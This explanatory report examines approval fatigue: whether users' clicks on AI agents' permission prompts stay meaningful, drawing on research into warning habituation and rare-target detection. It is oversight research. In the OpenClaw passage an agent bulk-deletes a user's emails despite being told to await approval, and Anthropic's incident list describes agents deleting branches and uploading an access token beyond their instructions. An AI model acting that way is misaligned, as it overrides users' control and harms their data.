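# Approval fatigue and whether users' consent to each agent action stays meaningful

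## What an AI agent asks for when it asks for approval

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. Agents edit files, run commands, send messages and make purchases, and some of these actions do irreversible damage. Many agents therefore show the user an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or deny an action before it runs. A long task can produce many of these prompts. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person faces more of them, whatever the cause. In its announcement *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, says that users who constantly click "approve" might not pay close attention to what they are approving. If that is right, a user's approval becomes less meaningful as the agent takes more actions in a session.

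### From a tool call to a click

Most current agents are built around a large language model, which by itself only produces text. To act, the model needs a program around it and a set of tools, which are functions the program can run for it, such as reading a file or sending an email. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a short structured message with the tool's name and inputs. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to outside software, gives an example in which the model calls a tool named "get_weather" with the input "New York". The program passes the call to the server that hosts the tool, then gives the returned temperature and conditions to the model, which chooses its next step. This loop repeats until the task is finished.

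An approval prompt appears after the model has written a tool call and before the program runs it. The program holds the call until the user answers.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug. The agent reads the project's files, mostly without asking, then proposes an edit, and the program stops for permission. After the developer allows the edit, the agent proposes to run the project's tests. The prompt for this step, which Anthropic reproduces in its documentation, has the title "Bash command", the description "Run the test suite", the command itself ("npm test") and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can say yes, say yes and stop further prompts for commands beginning with "npm test", say yes and hand later decisions to an automated reviewer, or say no. Saying no normally stops the agent's turn, but if she adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason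 and carries on. If the tests fail, the agent will make another edit and run the tests again, with a prompt for each step unless she has already waived it.

Claude Code works this way in what Anthropic now calls Manual mode. By late 2026, new interactive sessions instead start by default in a mode where a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

Work, an agent from the French company Mistral AI, asks the user to choose Continue, Always allow or Decline before it sends, posts, modifies or deletes anything in an outside service. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* tells users to check the recipients, subject, content and destination before they click Continue. It also warns that pressing the stop button may be too late, because users should consider an action done once it has reached the outside service.

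OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a similar card for actions in connected apps, with one more level of choice. The choices in the three products correspond roughly as follows.

| Product | Allow this action | Allow later actions too | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, shell command | Yes | "Don't ask again" for that kind of command, in this and future sessions on the same project; or switch to automated review | No |
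| Mistral's Work | Continue | Always allow, for that function until the session ends | Decline |
| ChatGPT, connected apps | Allow once | Allow low-risk actions on the same account; or Always allow, where the product offers it | Deny |

The middle column differs from its neighbours because someone who clicks "always allow" is deciding about actions the agent has not yet proposed. The click creates a standing rule, which is a decision in advance to allow, ask about or forbid a class of actions. How long the rule lasts depends on the product. In Work it expires with the session, but Claude Code saves the rule for a shell command in a settings file, so it still applies after the session ends.

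### Why a person stands at this point

The current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call. It recommends that applications present confirmation prompts and show users a tool's inputs before the call goes out, to guard against malicious or accidental data leaks. In internet standards, a capitalized SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason, unlike MUST, which marks a requirement.

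According to the overview of the Model Context Protocol specification, applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", and users should understand what a tool does before they authorize it. But this "must" is in lower case, and under the convention adopted on the same page, such words carry their formal meaning only when capitalized. The maintainers also concede that the protocol cannot enforce these principles, so whoever builds the application decides whether a user ever sees a prompt.

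*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them ask for approval while the agent is running. One reason to ask is the kind of action involved. OpenAI singles out actions that affect another service, expose sensitive information or are difficult to undo, such as sending an email, deleting a file or making a purchase. Another reason is that the agent may be acting on a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in a web page, email or file and that the model follows as though it came from the user. The agent may also simply make a mistake.

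Wang and colleagues argue that a human should do the checking because the user has information that nobody else has. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves most of the user's wishes unstated, and whether it is safe to delete every temporary file in a project depends on how that person works. They add that a model used to guard another model may be vulnerable to the same attack. Progress in AI could well weaken the argument about attacks, but it would do less about missing information, because even an excellent model can't find a preference that the user never stated and that left no trace in her files.

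### What one click is supposed to do

A click on Continue has three jobs, and discussions of approval prompts tend to run them together.

When the user presses the approve key, the program runs the tool call it was holding. This authorizes the action whatever the user's state of mind, so a child who pressed the key by accident would authorize it just as effectively.

The click is also supposed to express the user's consent. The agent sends the email in her name and makes the payment from her account, and her approval makes these her actions, or at least actions she agreed to. Companies and users may both point to that approval if something goes wrong. How far an unthinking click can establish her agreement is a question for theories of consent.

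Finally, the click is a safety check. The user acts as an inspector, and the natural measure of her performance is the catch rate, the share of harmful or unwanted actions she refuses.

The test command from the coding session shows that an approval can do one of these jobs without doing the others. "npm test" runs whatever script the project's configuration file names. Suppose an attacker has altered that script so that it also uploads the developer's passwords. She reads the prompt carefully, wants the tests to run, and clicks yes. She has authorized everything the script does, but she has consented only to the test run. Her review has also failed as a safety check, though she wasn't careless. An automated filter that blocked the upload would work as a safety check without expressing anyone's consent.

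### Enforced prompts and instructions to "ask first"

The surrounding program imposes the approval prompts described so far. An agent can also be instructed to ask for approval. The two mechanisms can look identical to a user for weeks, but they work differently. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while written instructions influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. Wang and colleagues consider written instructions no better than asking the agent to promise to behave.

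This difference mattered in a well-known case from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and is most useful with complete access to the user's digital life. She asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer running it and killed the processes.

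She thought this happened because the real inbox was too big. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the agent condenses the earlier part into a shorter version, which is called compaction. She said the instruction to wait was lost during compaction, but she was not certain. She had also tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one.

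Reports of the damage vary. Windows Central puts it at hundreds of emails. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, told an industry congress that the agent had deleted the "entire inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete emails. All of these accounts go back to Yue's posts, and they agree that she had told the agent to get her approval and that it went ahead without it.

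An approval prompt that the program enforces does not depend on the model's memory. If the email tool had required a click before deleting anything, the messages would have stayed where they were even if compaction had erased the instruction. OpenClaw has such a setting for commands on the user's computer, but its documentation, as of May 2026, describes a default in which those commands run without approval prompts. The documentation does not show how Yue's own copy was set up in February. After the incident, the agent told her that it had added another written instruction to its memory, a "hard rule" to show its plan and get approval first.

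The agent never gave Yue the chance to refuse, so approval fatigue played no part in this. Fatigue becomes a problem only once the prompts reliably appear.

### When an approval is meaningful

Here, an approval counts as meaningful if the person giving it paid attention to the request, understood it, could tell a harmful request from a harmless one, and was free to refuse.

Attention is the simplest of these conditions. The user has to have looked at the specific request, not just the familiar box it appeared in. Understanding requires more, because a person may read "find build -type f -delete" carefully and still not know that it deletes every file under the "build" folder.

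A user can understand an action without being able to tell whether it is harmful. For example, an agent may ask to send an email to an address one letter away from a colleague's. The user understands that the agent will send this text to that address, but she has no way of knowing that the address belongs to a stranger. The developer with the altered test script is in the same position, because the fact that would have changed her answer was not on the screen.

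How free users are to refuse depends on what happens when they do. In Work, the agent skips the step or asks how to proceed, which is a minor inconvenience. Refusing is harder if the agent has no other way to do the job and the job is due in an hour. If declining in practice means abandoning the task, users have some freedom to refuse, but not much.

All four conditions can be met to varying degrees, and which ones are needed depends on whether a click serves as authorization, consent or a safety check. Authorization requires none of them. Consent requires attention, understanding and freedom to refuse. A safety check requires that users can tell harmful actions from safe ones and feel able to refuse the harmful ones.

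### The argument

Worries about approval fatigue usually take the form of a remark in passing, such as the comment by Wang and colleagues that users become "OK-button machines". Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Agents that refer many of their actions to the user produce many prompts, and nearly all of these prompts concern harmless actions.
2. People who see many such prompts stop examining them.
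3. An unexamined approval neither expresses the user's will nor catches harm.
4. Therefore per-action approval, a design in which each action or each action of a broad class needs its own approval, does not stay meaningful at volume.

The first premise could be true of one agent product and false of another. The number of prompts depends on which actions the designer decides need approval. The base rate, the share of approval prompts that concern a harmful or unwanted action, depends on the model, the task and whether anyone is attacking the agent. The premise would be false for a product that rarely asked for approval and asked mostly about actions worth refusing, so the argument would not apply to it. Sandboxes (enforced limits on the files and network addresses an agent can reach) and automated review are attempts to build such a product.

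The word "stop" in the second premise could mean that people end up looking at nothing, or only that they give the fortieth prompt somewhat less attention than the fourth. The weaker claim is easier to establish but supports a weaker conclusion, since a user who is half as attentive may still notice an email addressed to the wrong client. The remedy also depends on what causes the decline. If the number of prompts alone causes it, the only remedy is to ask less often. If it happens partly because the prompts all look alike or carry too little information, better prompts would help.

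Premise 3 makes two claims, one about catching harm and one about the user's will, and a reader can accept one without the other. The first is close to a truism, since a person who hasn't looked at a harmful request can refuse it only by luck. The second is much more open to dispute. Someone who clicks through without reading may sincerely want the agent to get on with the job, so she may be consenting to its judgement rather than to the particular action. If that counts as consent, high-volume approvals still partly express the user's will, even though they fail as a safety check.

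The conclusion doesn't apply to someone who approves a plan at the start, sets rules in advance, or inspects the finished work. The premises also don't specify how many prompts amount to "volume", and the number may be quite different for a developer who answers forty in an afternoon than for someone who approves three emails a day.

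## How attention falls when a warning repeats

Most of the evidence for the second premise, that people who see many prompts stop examining them, comes from experiments on computer security warnings. Researchers usually attribute the decline to habituation, in which repeating a stimulus weakens the response to it. But approval fatigue can have other causes, such as tiredness, which calls for a break rather than the change in a prompt's appearance that may be enough to counter habituation.

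### Habituation and three things that resemble it

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation through dual-process theory, which dates from 1970. A person forms a mental model of a warning when she first sees it. Each time the warning returns, she unconsciously compares it with that model, and if they match, she relies on the model and pays less attention to the screen. The model weakens with time, so her attention partly recovers when she hasn't seen the warning for a while. Her attention also revives when a warning doesn't match the model.

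People don't choose to habituate. Biologists have found habituation in every organism they have studied, including single-celled protozoa. It differs from habit, which links a cue to an action that has served the person well before. A developer who always presses "yes" when the box appears has a habit, and she has also habituated if she no longer takes in the text inside it.

From the outside, a user who has habituated looks much like one who is tired, one who has decided that reading isn't worth her time, or one who no longer believes the warnings after a run of false alarms. They all click quickly. But they should react differently to a rest and to a change in the warning's appearance:

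| Cause of the quick click | After a night's rest | When the same warning looks different |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention partly returns | Attention returns |
| Tiredness | Attention returns | Attention stays low |
| A decision not to read | Attention stays low | Attention stays low |
| Distrust after false alarms | Attention stays low | Attention stays low |

Researchers can also test for tiredness more directly by showing a person something entirely new. A tired person responds weakly to everything, so she should respond weakly to that too. To tell distrust from a decision not to read, researchers would need a warning that turned out to be true. That should restore some trust, but it might not change the behavior of a person who thinks reading warnings isn't worth the effort.

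These causes are hard to separate completely. Vance and colleagues describe habituation as filtering out stimuli that have led to nothing relevant, and people come to distrust an alarm for much the same reason.

### The drop after the second viewing

Earlier studies had mostly inferred habituation from what people clicked. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) measured brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning and kept falling with further exposures. According to the Ars Technica article *MRIs show our brains shutting down when we see security prompts* (2015), the study's 25 participants each viewed 560 images, and the overall drop after 13 exposures was large. Anderson and colleagues called habituation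 "largely obligatory" and concluded that training users to be more vigilant could not solve the problem on its own.

A weaker signal in a brain scan doesn't prove that a person has stopped reading, because a familiar image may take less work to recognize. Neuroscientists still disagree about why the signal weakens. Some think the cells involved respond less for a while after firing, and others think the brain responds less to what it expects. If expectation is the reason, the weaker response is harmless as long as the content is the same, but becomes a problem when a harmful request appears in the usual dialog box.

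Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, found a similar drop for neutral images in the same brain regions, so a warning's subject matter doesn't seem to prevent the drop. They also saw activity rise in the default mode network, a group of brain regions associated with mind wandering.

As a remedy, Anderson and colleagues proposed the polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance each time it is shown. Of the twelve variations they designed, four held attention best: a symbol such as an exclamation mark, a red background, a jiggling motion and a zoom. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) tested these four on 80 people at their own computers. It used mouse movements as a stand-in for attention, because a person who moves quickly to the button has probably not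 stopped to read. In a talk summarized by Temple University (2017), Kirwan described a mouse-tracking task of this kind, in which people installed Chrome extensions that asked for permissions ranging from mild to deeply concerning. People habituated less to the changing warnings than to conventional ones.

### Five days in a scanner

A single session can't show whether attention recovers overnight. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues scanned 15 people at the same time each day for five days while tracking their eye movements. Each day the participants saw 40 different warnings four times each, mixed in with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings never changed, while the other half had four variations, each shown once a day. The researchers also included 20 new software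 pictures every day as a baseline, to separate habituation to repeated images from a general decline due to tiredness.

Attention fell within each session and over the week. Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per viewing on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, about a fifth fewer. The time they spent looking fell by about a ninth. Vance and colleagues call the drop in attention dramatic, but on average participants were still looking, only somewhat less. The set-up may have kept the figures high, since each picture stayed up for three seconds and participants had nothing to do but rate it.

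Participants' attention recovered slightly overnight. The number of fixations (points where the eyes rest) rose by about 0.37 between the last viewing of a warning on one day and the first on the next. Brain scans showed recovery in nearly every relevant area on days two to four, but none on day five. The overnight recovery was too small to offset the effect of continued exposure. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly over the week, but it did not recover more overnight.

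### Three weeks of app permissions

People might barely glance at a familiar warning and still respond correctly, because they recognize it and know what to do. The 2018 paper by Vance and colleagues therefore adds a field experiment that measured decisions. Of these studies, this experiment most closely resembles an agent's approval prompt, since participants could grant or refuse the specific permissions requested in each warning.

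The researchers built an app store for Android phones and told the university students taking part that somebody else ran it. Every weekday for three weeks, the students had to choose three apps out of ten, install them and rank them. When a student clicked "Download", a box listed the permissions the app requested. The students were supposed to refuse four permissions: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling browsing data. They had to pass a quiz on these before they began, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

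One group always saw the same warning box, although the permissions listed in it varied. The other group saw a box that changed its appearance each time, using 16 designs, half of them animated. The analysis covered the 102 students who took part on at least seven days. They saw an average of 4.74 warnings per weekday. Both groups began by refusing 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. By the end, the group with changing warnings refused 76% and the group with static warnings refused 55%.

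The effect of any single warning was tiny. In the statistical model that Vance and colleagues fitted, each additional static warning lowered the logarithm of the odds of refusal by 0.027, which takes a little under 3% off the odds. At 4.74 warnings a day, a student saw about 71 in three weeks. The model starts with odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of refusing, and after 71 warnings these shrink to

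8 × e^(−0.027 × 71) ≈ 1.2 to 1,

or a refusal rate of about 54%, close to what the researchers observed. With changing warnings, each showing took only a little over 1% off the odds.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they may have learned that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues accept that distrust may have contributed, but point out that the group with changing warnings had just as little reason to believe them and its adherence still fell much less. This is a good answer for the 21-point gap between the groups, because distrust should have affected both alike. It does not explain the 11-point drop in the group with changing warnings, which could be due to habituation, distrust or impatience with a daily chore. Students were also more likely to refuse after a day or more without warnings, as the theory of habituation predicts, but the statistical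 support was weak.

### What a changing appearance can't supply

Changing the look of approval prompts would take little work. In the five-day experiment, four simple variations were enough to keep an advantage all week, even though participants saw them a total of 80 times a day.

But of the four conditions for a meaningful approval, polymorphic design helps only with attention. The students in the field experiment already knew which permissions to refuse, whereas a developer may look closely at a shell command because the box around it has turned red and still not know what the command does. The changes are also random, so a harmless request is as likely to jiggle as a harmful one.

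In their 2017 paper, Vance and colleagues recommend removing routine alerts and using the changing designs only for important messages. For an agent, this would require software that can tell which requests are important, a judgement that per-action approval leaves to the user.

### When harmless notifications dull a real warning

People can also pay less attention to a warning they have never seen before if it resembles messages they are used to dismissing. Psychologists call this generalization. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested it on 600 people from an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The participants sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and animations, with ten seconds for each. After each picture, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. For half of the participants, a simulated security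 message from the Firefox browser replaced the first notification. The other half saw the message after dismissing 14 notifications.

Only two of the four security messages looked much like the score notification. The click-through rates below, calculated from the odds in the paper, are the percentages of people who accepted the message and went ahead.

| Security message | Resembles the notification? | Seen first | Seen after 14 notifications |
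|---|---|---|---|
| Website asks for the user's location | Strongly | 25% | 46% |
| Website asks to install an extension | Fairly strongly | 25% | 39% |
| Browser offers to save a program file | Little | 3% | 3% |
| Browser offers to open a spreadsheet with macros | Little | 13% | 8% |

Fourteen harmless clicks nearly doubled the share of people who gave away their location. The increase for the extension request was borderline significant, and the other two messages showed no significant change. People also moved the mouse faster when a security message came late, and they answered the location request in about three seconds instead of four.

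To check for tiredness, Vance and colleagues showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck in place of a security message. People took about as long to respond to the duck after 14 notifications as they did at the start, which suggests they weren't simply tired. The researchers concede that some participants may have become absorbed in the sorting or learned where to click.

The paper's evidence for generalization is stronger than its evidence that generalization depends on visual resemblance. The messages differed in their requests as well as their appearance, and hardly anyone agreed to save the program file even when that message came first. Reactions to that message also became about half a second faster (p = 0.021), although the paper treats this as no change.

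*The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same main title, adds two field experiments and another fMRI study. It reports that developers can reduce generalization by making warnings look different from notifications or require a different kind of response. It also argues that generalization can occur even in people who can consciously tell the two apart.

Habituation generalizes easily when an agent presents every shell command in the same box. The box for running the tests differs from the box for deleting a folder only in its line of text. Users also bring habituation from elsewhere. An analysis of 40,191 Android users, cited in the 2019 paper, found an average of 26 notifications a day.

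### From five warnings a day to dozens an hour

These results support the weaker form of the second premise well. Repetition lowers attention from the second viewing on, and within three weeks it can make people accept requests they know they should refuse. The results do not establish the stronger form, that people stop examining prompts altogether. Even the students with static warnings refused more than half of the forbidden apps at the end.

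A developer who answers forty prompts in an afternoon will pass the students' three-week total on her second day, but her refusal rate won't necessarily follow the same curve. The students had a night between sessions and a weekend after every five days, whereas her prompts may come minutes apart and leave little time for attention to recover, which suggests a steeper fall. The fall may also level off. In the Batman experiment, people dismissed the score notification faster and faster at first, but mostly stopped speeding up after about four showings. An agent's prompts also concern the user's own work, which may hold her attention better than an assigned task. The changing text of the commands might help too, although the static group's refusal rate fell even though its lists of permissions varied.

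The scanner experiments came closer to an agent's pace, with 160 warnings in about 15 minutes, but they measured attention rather than decisions. Only studies of people supervising agents can show how many harmful actions people catch over a long coding session.

The students also had far more practice at refusing than an agent's user is likely to get. Of the 7,248 warnings they saw, 2,695 (37%) listed a forbidden permission. If the first premise is right and nearly all of an agent's prompts are harmless, a user may see hundreds of them before one she should refuse.

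## Why rare danger is missed, and when skipping a prompt is reasonable

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. It is different from habituation, which depends on how often the same prompt appears. Rarity can also make it reasonable to skip a prompt, because if nearly every request is harmless, reading all of them may take a user more time than it saves.

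### Rare targets in X-rays and photographs

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), using images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers proposed that each time people correctly decide an image has no target, they give up a little sooner on the next one, until they often stop too early to find a target that is there.

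*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) repeated the experiment with 20 people, who looked for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them could also press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed, no correction key | Tools missed, with correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
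| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With the key, the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. Many of the misses had therefore been slips, in which people noticed the tool just after pressing "absent". A user who notices a bad command just after approving it is usually worse off, because the program runs the command as soon as she clicks.

Other remedies have mostly disappointed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at.

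People can miss a target because they can't tell it from a harmless item, or because they want more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes in a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "absent", by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias.

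If this carries over to approval prompts, a user who rarely sees dangerous commands can still recognize one, but it has to look more alarming before she refuses it. Per-action approval could then let harmful actions through even if she pays attention to every prompt.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. An agent's user gets similar feedback, because after most approvals the tests run or the file appears and nothing bad happens.

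Few of these studies tested rates below 1%, and an agent's harmful requests may be much rarer than that. Mitroff and Biggs studied a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These frequencies are for each kind of item, so players may also have been less familiar with the rarest ones.

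### Rare cancers and rare attacks

Evidence from people's actual work is more mixed. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes how he and his colleagues slipped 100 extra cases, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of a Boston breast-screening service, at one or two a week. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news report on the study. Becker and colleagues count this work as evidence that trained radiologists are susceptible to the effect. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

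Email is closer to an approval prompt, since the reader has to judge a request rather than find an object in a picture. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people do simulated clerical work that involved 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of each participant's messages. They were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer. The sample was small, at 33 students according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), and each participant in the 1% condition received only three attacks.

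A later attempt to replicate the result failed. *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023), a master's thesis, used real emails with phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%, and found no significant difference in miss rates between the groups. One null result doesn't refute the effect, but the only positive study is small, so it is unclear how strongly rarity affects judgements about text. The evidence for expecting the effect in approval prompts comes mainly from studies of visual search.

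### Herley's argument for ignoring security advice

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that ignoring a rare danger can be the better choice. Following security advice takes every user some effort every day, while an attack harms only the few who fall victim. He adds that the harm is mostly lost time, and that users care about the average harm rather than the worst case. For most advice, the effort is greater than the average harm it prevents, so he concludes that users are rational to reject it.

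Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. The average loss is then 6 minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow uses more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack. For phishing, Herley used a victimization rate of 0.37% a year, which gives an average loss of 2.2 minutes. Users who spent one minute a day checking web addresses would lose 365 minutes a year, 164 times the average loss from phishing.

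Herley accepts that much of the advice is beneficial, but objects that the people who give it treat users' time as if it had no value.

His evidence about the costs is stronger than his evidence that users weigh them. He infers the weighing largely from users ignoring the advice, and he stresses that nobody has good data on how often most attacks succeed. People who had simply habituated would also ignore the advice, without weighing anything. The argument can therefore show that skipping a prompt is sometimes reasonable, but not that this is why people skip.

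### What it costs to catch one harmful action

Herley's test carries over to approval prompts with little change. Reading a prompt pays when

base rate × catch rate × loss > cost of reading.

The base rate is still the share of prompts that are harmful. The catch rate here applies only when the user reads the prompts; for simplicity, we assume she catches nothing when she doesn't. The loss is the average damage from one harmful action if it runs. The cost of reading is the time spent on one prompt, plus any lost concentration. The loss and the cost must be in the same unit, such as hours of work.

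The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements of any product. Suppose one prompt in 2,000 is harmful, and the user takes 15 seconds to read each one. She reads for

2,000 × 15 seconds = 30,000 seconds ≈ 8.3 hours

for every harmful action she meets. If she catches 60% of them, each catch costs her 8.3 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 13.9 hours of reading. A developer who gets forty prompts in an afternoon would spend ten minutes of each afternoon reading and would meet a harmful action about once in fifty afternoons.

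Reading the prompts breaks even when the typical harmful action would take 13.9 hours to repair. If that action deletes a file she can rebuild in an hour, she does better to skip the prompts. If it wipes a database that would take three weeks to restore, she should read them.

Removing harmless prompts lowers the break-even point. If the agent's designers halve them, one prompt in about 1,000 is harmful, and each catch costs half as much:

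| Prompts per harmful action | Reading time per harmful action met | Reading time per harmful action caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8.3 hours | 13.9 hours |
| 1,000 | 4.2 hours | 6.9 hours |
| 200 | 50 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| 20 | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |

The table uses a catch rate of 60% in every row. If the prevalence effect applies, the catch rate would be lower in the top rows and higher in the bottom ones, so cutting harmless prompts would help more than the table suggests. At a catch rate of 27%, the figure for the rarest items in the game, each catch in the top row would take about 31 hours.

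Blocking harmful actions before the user sees them makes such actions rarer among those she reviews. As automation removes more attacks, people become more likely to miss the ones that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call the "prevalence paradox". The automation can still be well worth having. Suppose a filter blocks 90 of every 100 harmful actions, and the user's catch rate on the other ten falls from 60% to 30%. Seven harmful actions now get through, compared with 40 when she reviewed everything alone.

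In the model, all prompts are also equally likely to be harmful, but a user doesn't have to treat them alike. She can read the requests that delete or send something and approve the test runs without reading them. This saves most of the reading time, but it fails when a routine request is harmful, as with the altered test script.

### When the average loss is the wrong measure

The main objection to Herley's reasoning is that a single loss may be irreversible or fall on other people. In his banking examples, somebody usually repaired the damage. US rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorized transfer to $50 if she reported it within two days, and several large institutions promised to refund everything.

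Most of what an agent can do has no such guarantee. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents inside the company in which an agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. In another example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

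When a prompt could lead to an irreversible loss, reading it may be sensible even if we enter that loss in the formula as a very large number and skipping still comes out better on average. Averages are a good guide only for someone who can absorb the bad outcome. A lawyer who loses the only copy of a client's evidence can't make up for it with the seconds she saved on 1,999 other prompts. People buy insurance for the same reason, even though the premiums exceed the average payout.

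When an action could harm others, skipping the prompt can be in the user's interest but not theirs, because she saves the time and they share the loss. Suppose a harmful action makes the user and four colleagues each lose 8 hours of work. Her own loss is below the 13.9-hour break-even point, so skipping is in her interest. The team loses 40 hours in total, so it would want her to read the prompt.

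This second objection doesn't undermine Herley's figures for phishing, because he also compares users' effort with everyone's combined losses. He estimates US phishing losses at $60 million a year, including what banks absorb, and values a minute a day of every online adult's time at $15.9 billion a year. The objection is stronger when his conclusion is applied to agents, because one approval can damage systems that many people share.

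### Approval rates and carelessness

A high approval rate alone can't show that users approve prompts reflexively. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts and takes this as a sign that many of them click reflexively, which may well be right. But if one request in 2,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.95% of prompts, a reviewer who caught 60% of the harmful ones would approve 99.97%, and a person who never looked would approve 100%.

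Users who approve 97% of requests may be reviewing perfectly, refusing exactly the 3% that are unwanted, or they may be refusing 3% for trivial reasons and approving every dangerous request.

To calculate the catch rate, researchers need to know how many harmful requests users approved as well as how many they refused. Ordinary usage logs don't mark which approved requests were harmful. Anthropic collected only 52 real cases of overreach, meaning actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. Some of these were found because an employee had refused them, so the collection can't show how often employees refuse.

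Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The company examined only flagged sessions and counted sessions rather than prompts, so this figure is not a base rate.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted prompts

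Researchers can get around the missing labels by planting harmful prompts. The program shows a dangerous request at a known moment, ensures that approving it has no effect, and records the answer. If one request in 2,000 is harmful, researchers would have to check about 60,000 ordinary prompts to find 30 harmful ones, whereas they can plant 30 directly. Anthropic used this method in a trial with paid testers.

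Airports use an ongoing version of this called Threat Image Projection, which Becker and colleagues describe. The system inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they spot one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

Planting test prompts can distort the vigilance they are meant to measure. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the real trials. They found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed 50 planted targets with feedback into 250 real trials. Further experiments suggested that this happened because the planted targets made targets seem more common. Frequent planting would therefore make users look more vigilant than they normally are, so a realistic measurement needs many people who each see very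 few planted prompts. Knowing they are being watched can have a similar effect, since people also detect more targets when researchers film them.

The result also depends on which commands the researchers plant. Most people might refuse a command that plainly deletes the whole disk, but this would reveal little about whether they would notice an email address that was one letter off. Researchers also have to count refusals of harmless requests, because a user who refused everything would catch every planted command but leave the agent unable to do anything.

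## Permission dialogs on computers, phones and websites

Unlike the students in the app-store experiment, ordinary users are not taught which permissions to refuse. Their answers to permission dialogs therefore show how often people understand what they are allowing, which is the second condition for a meaningful approval. Microsoft, Mozilla and Google have recorded far more of these answers than a laboratory study could collect.

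### Windows User Account Control

In Windows Vista, Microsoft introduced User Account Control, which asks for approval before a program changes the system. Ben Fathi, then a Microsoft vice president, wrote in the post *User Account Control* that about three quarters of machines outside managed settings had a single account with full administrator rights. Any program on such a machine, including a virus, could turn off the firewall or alter Windows itself.

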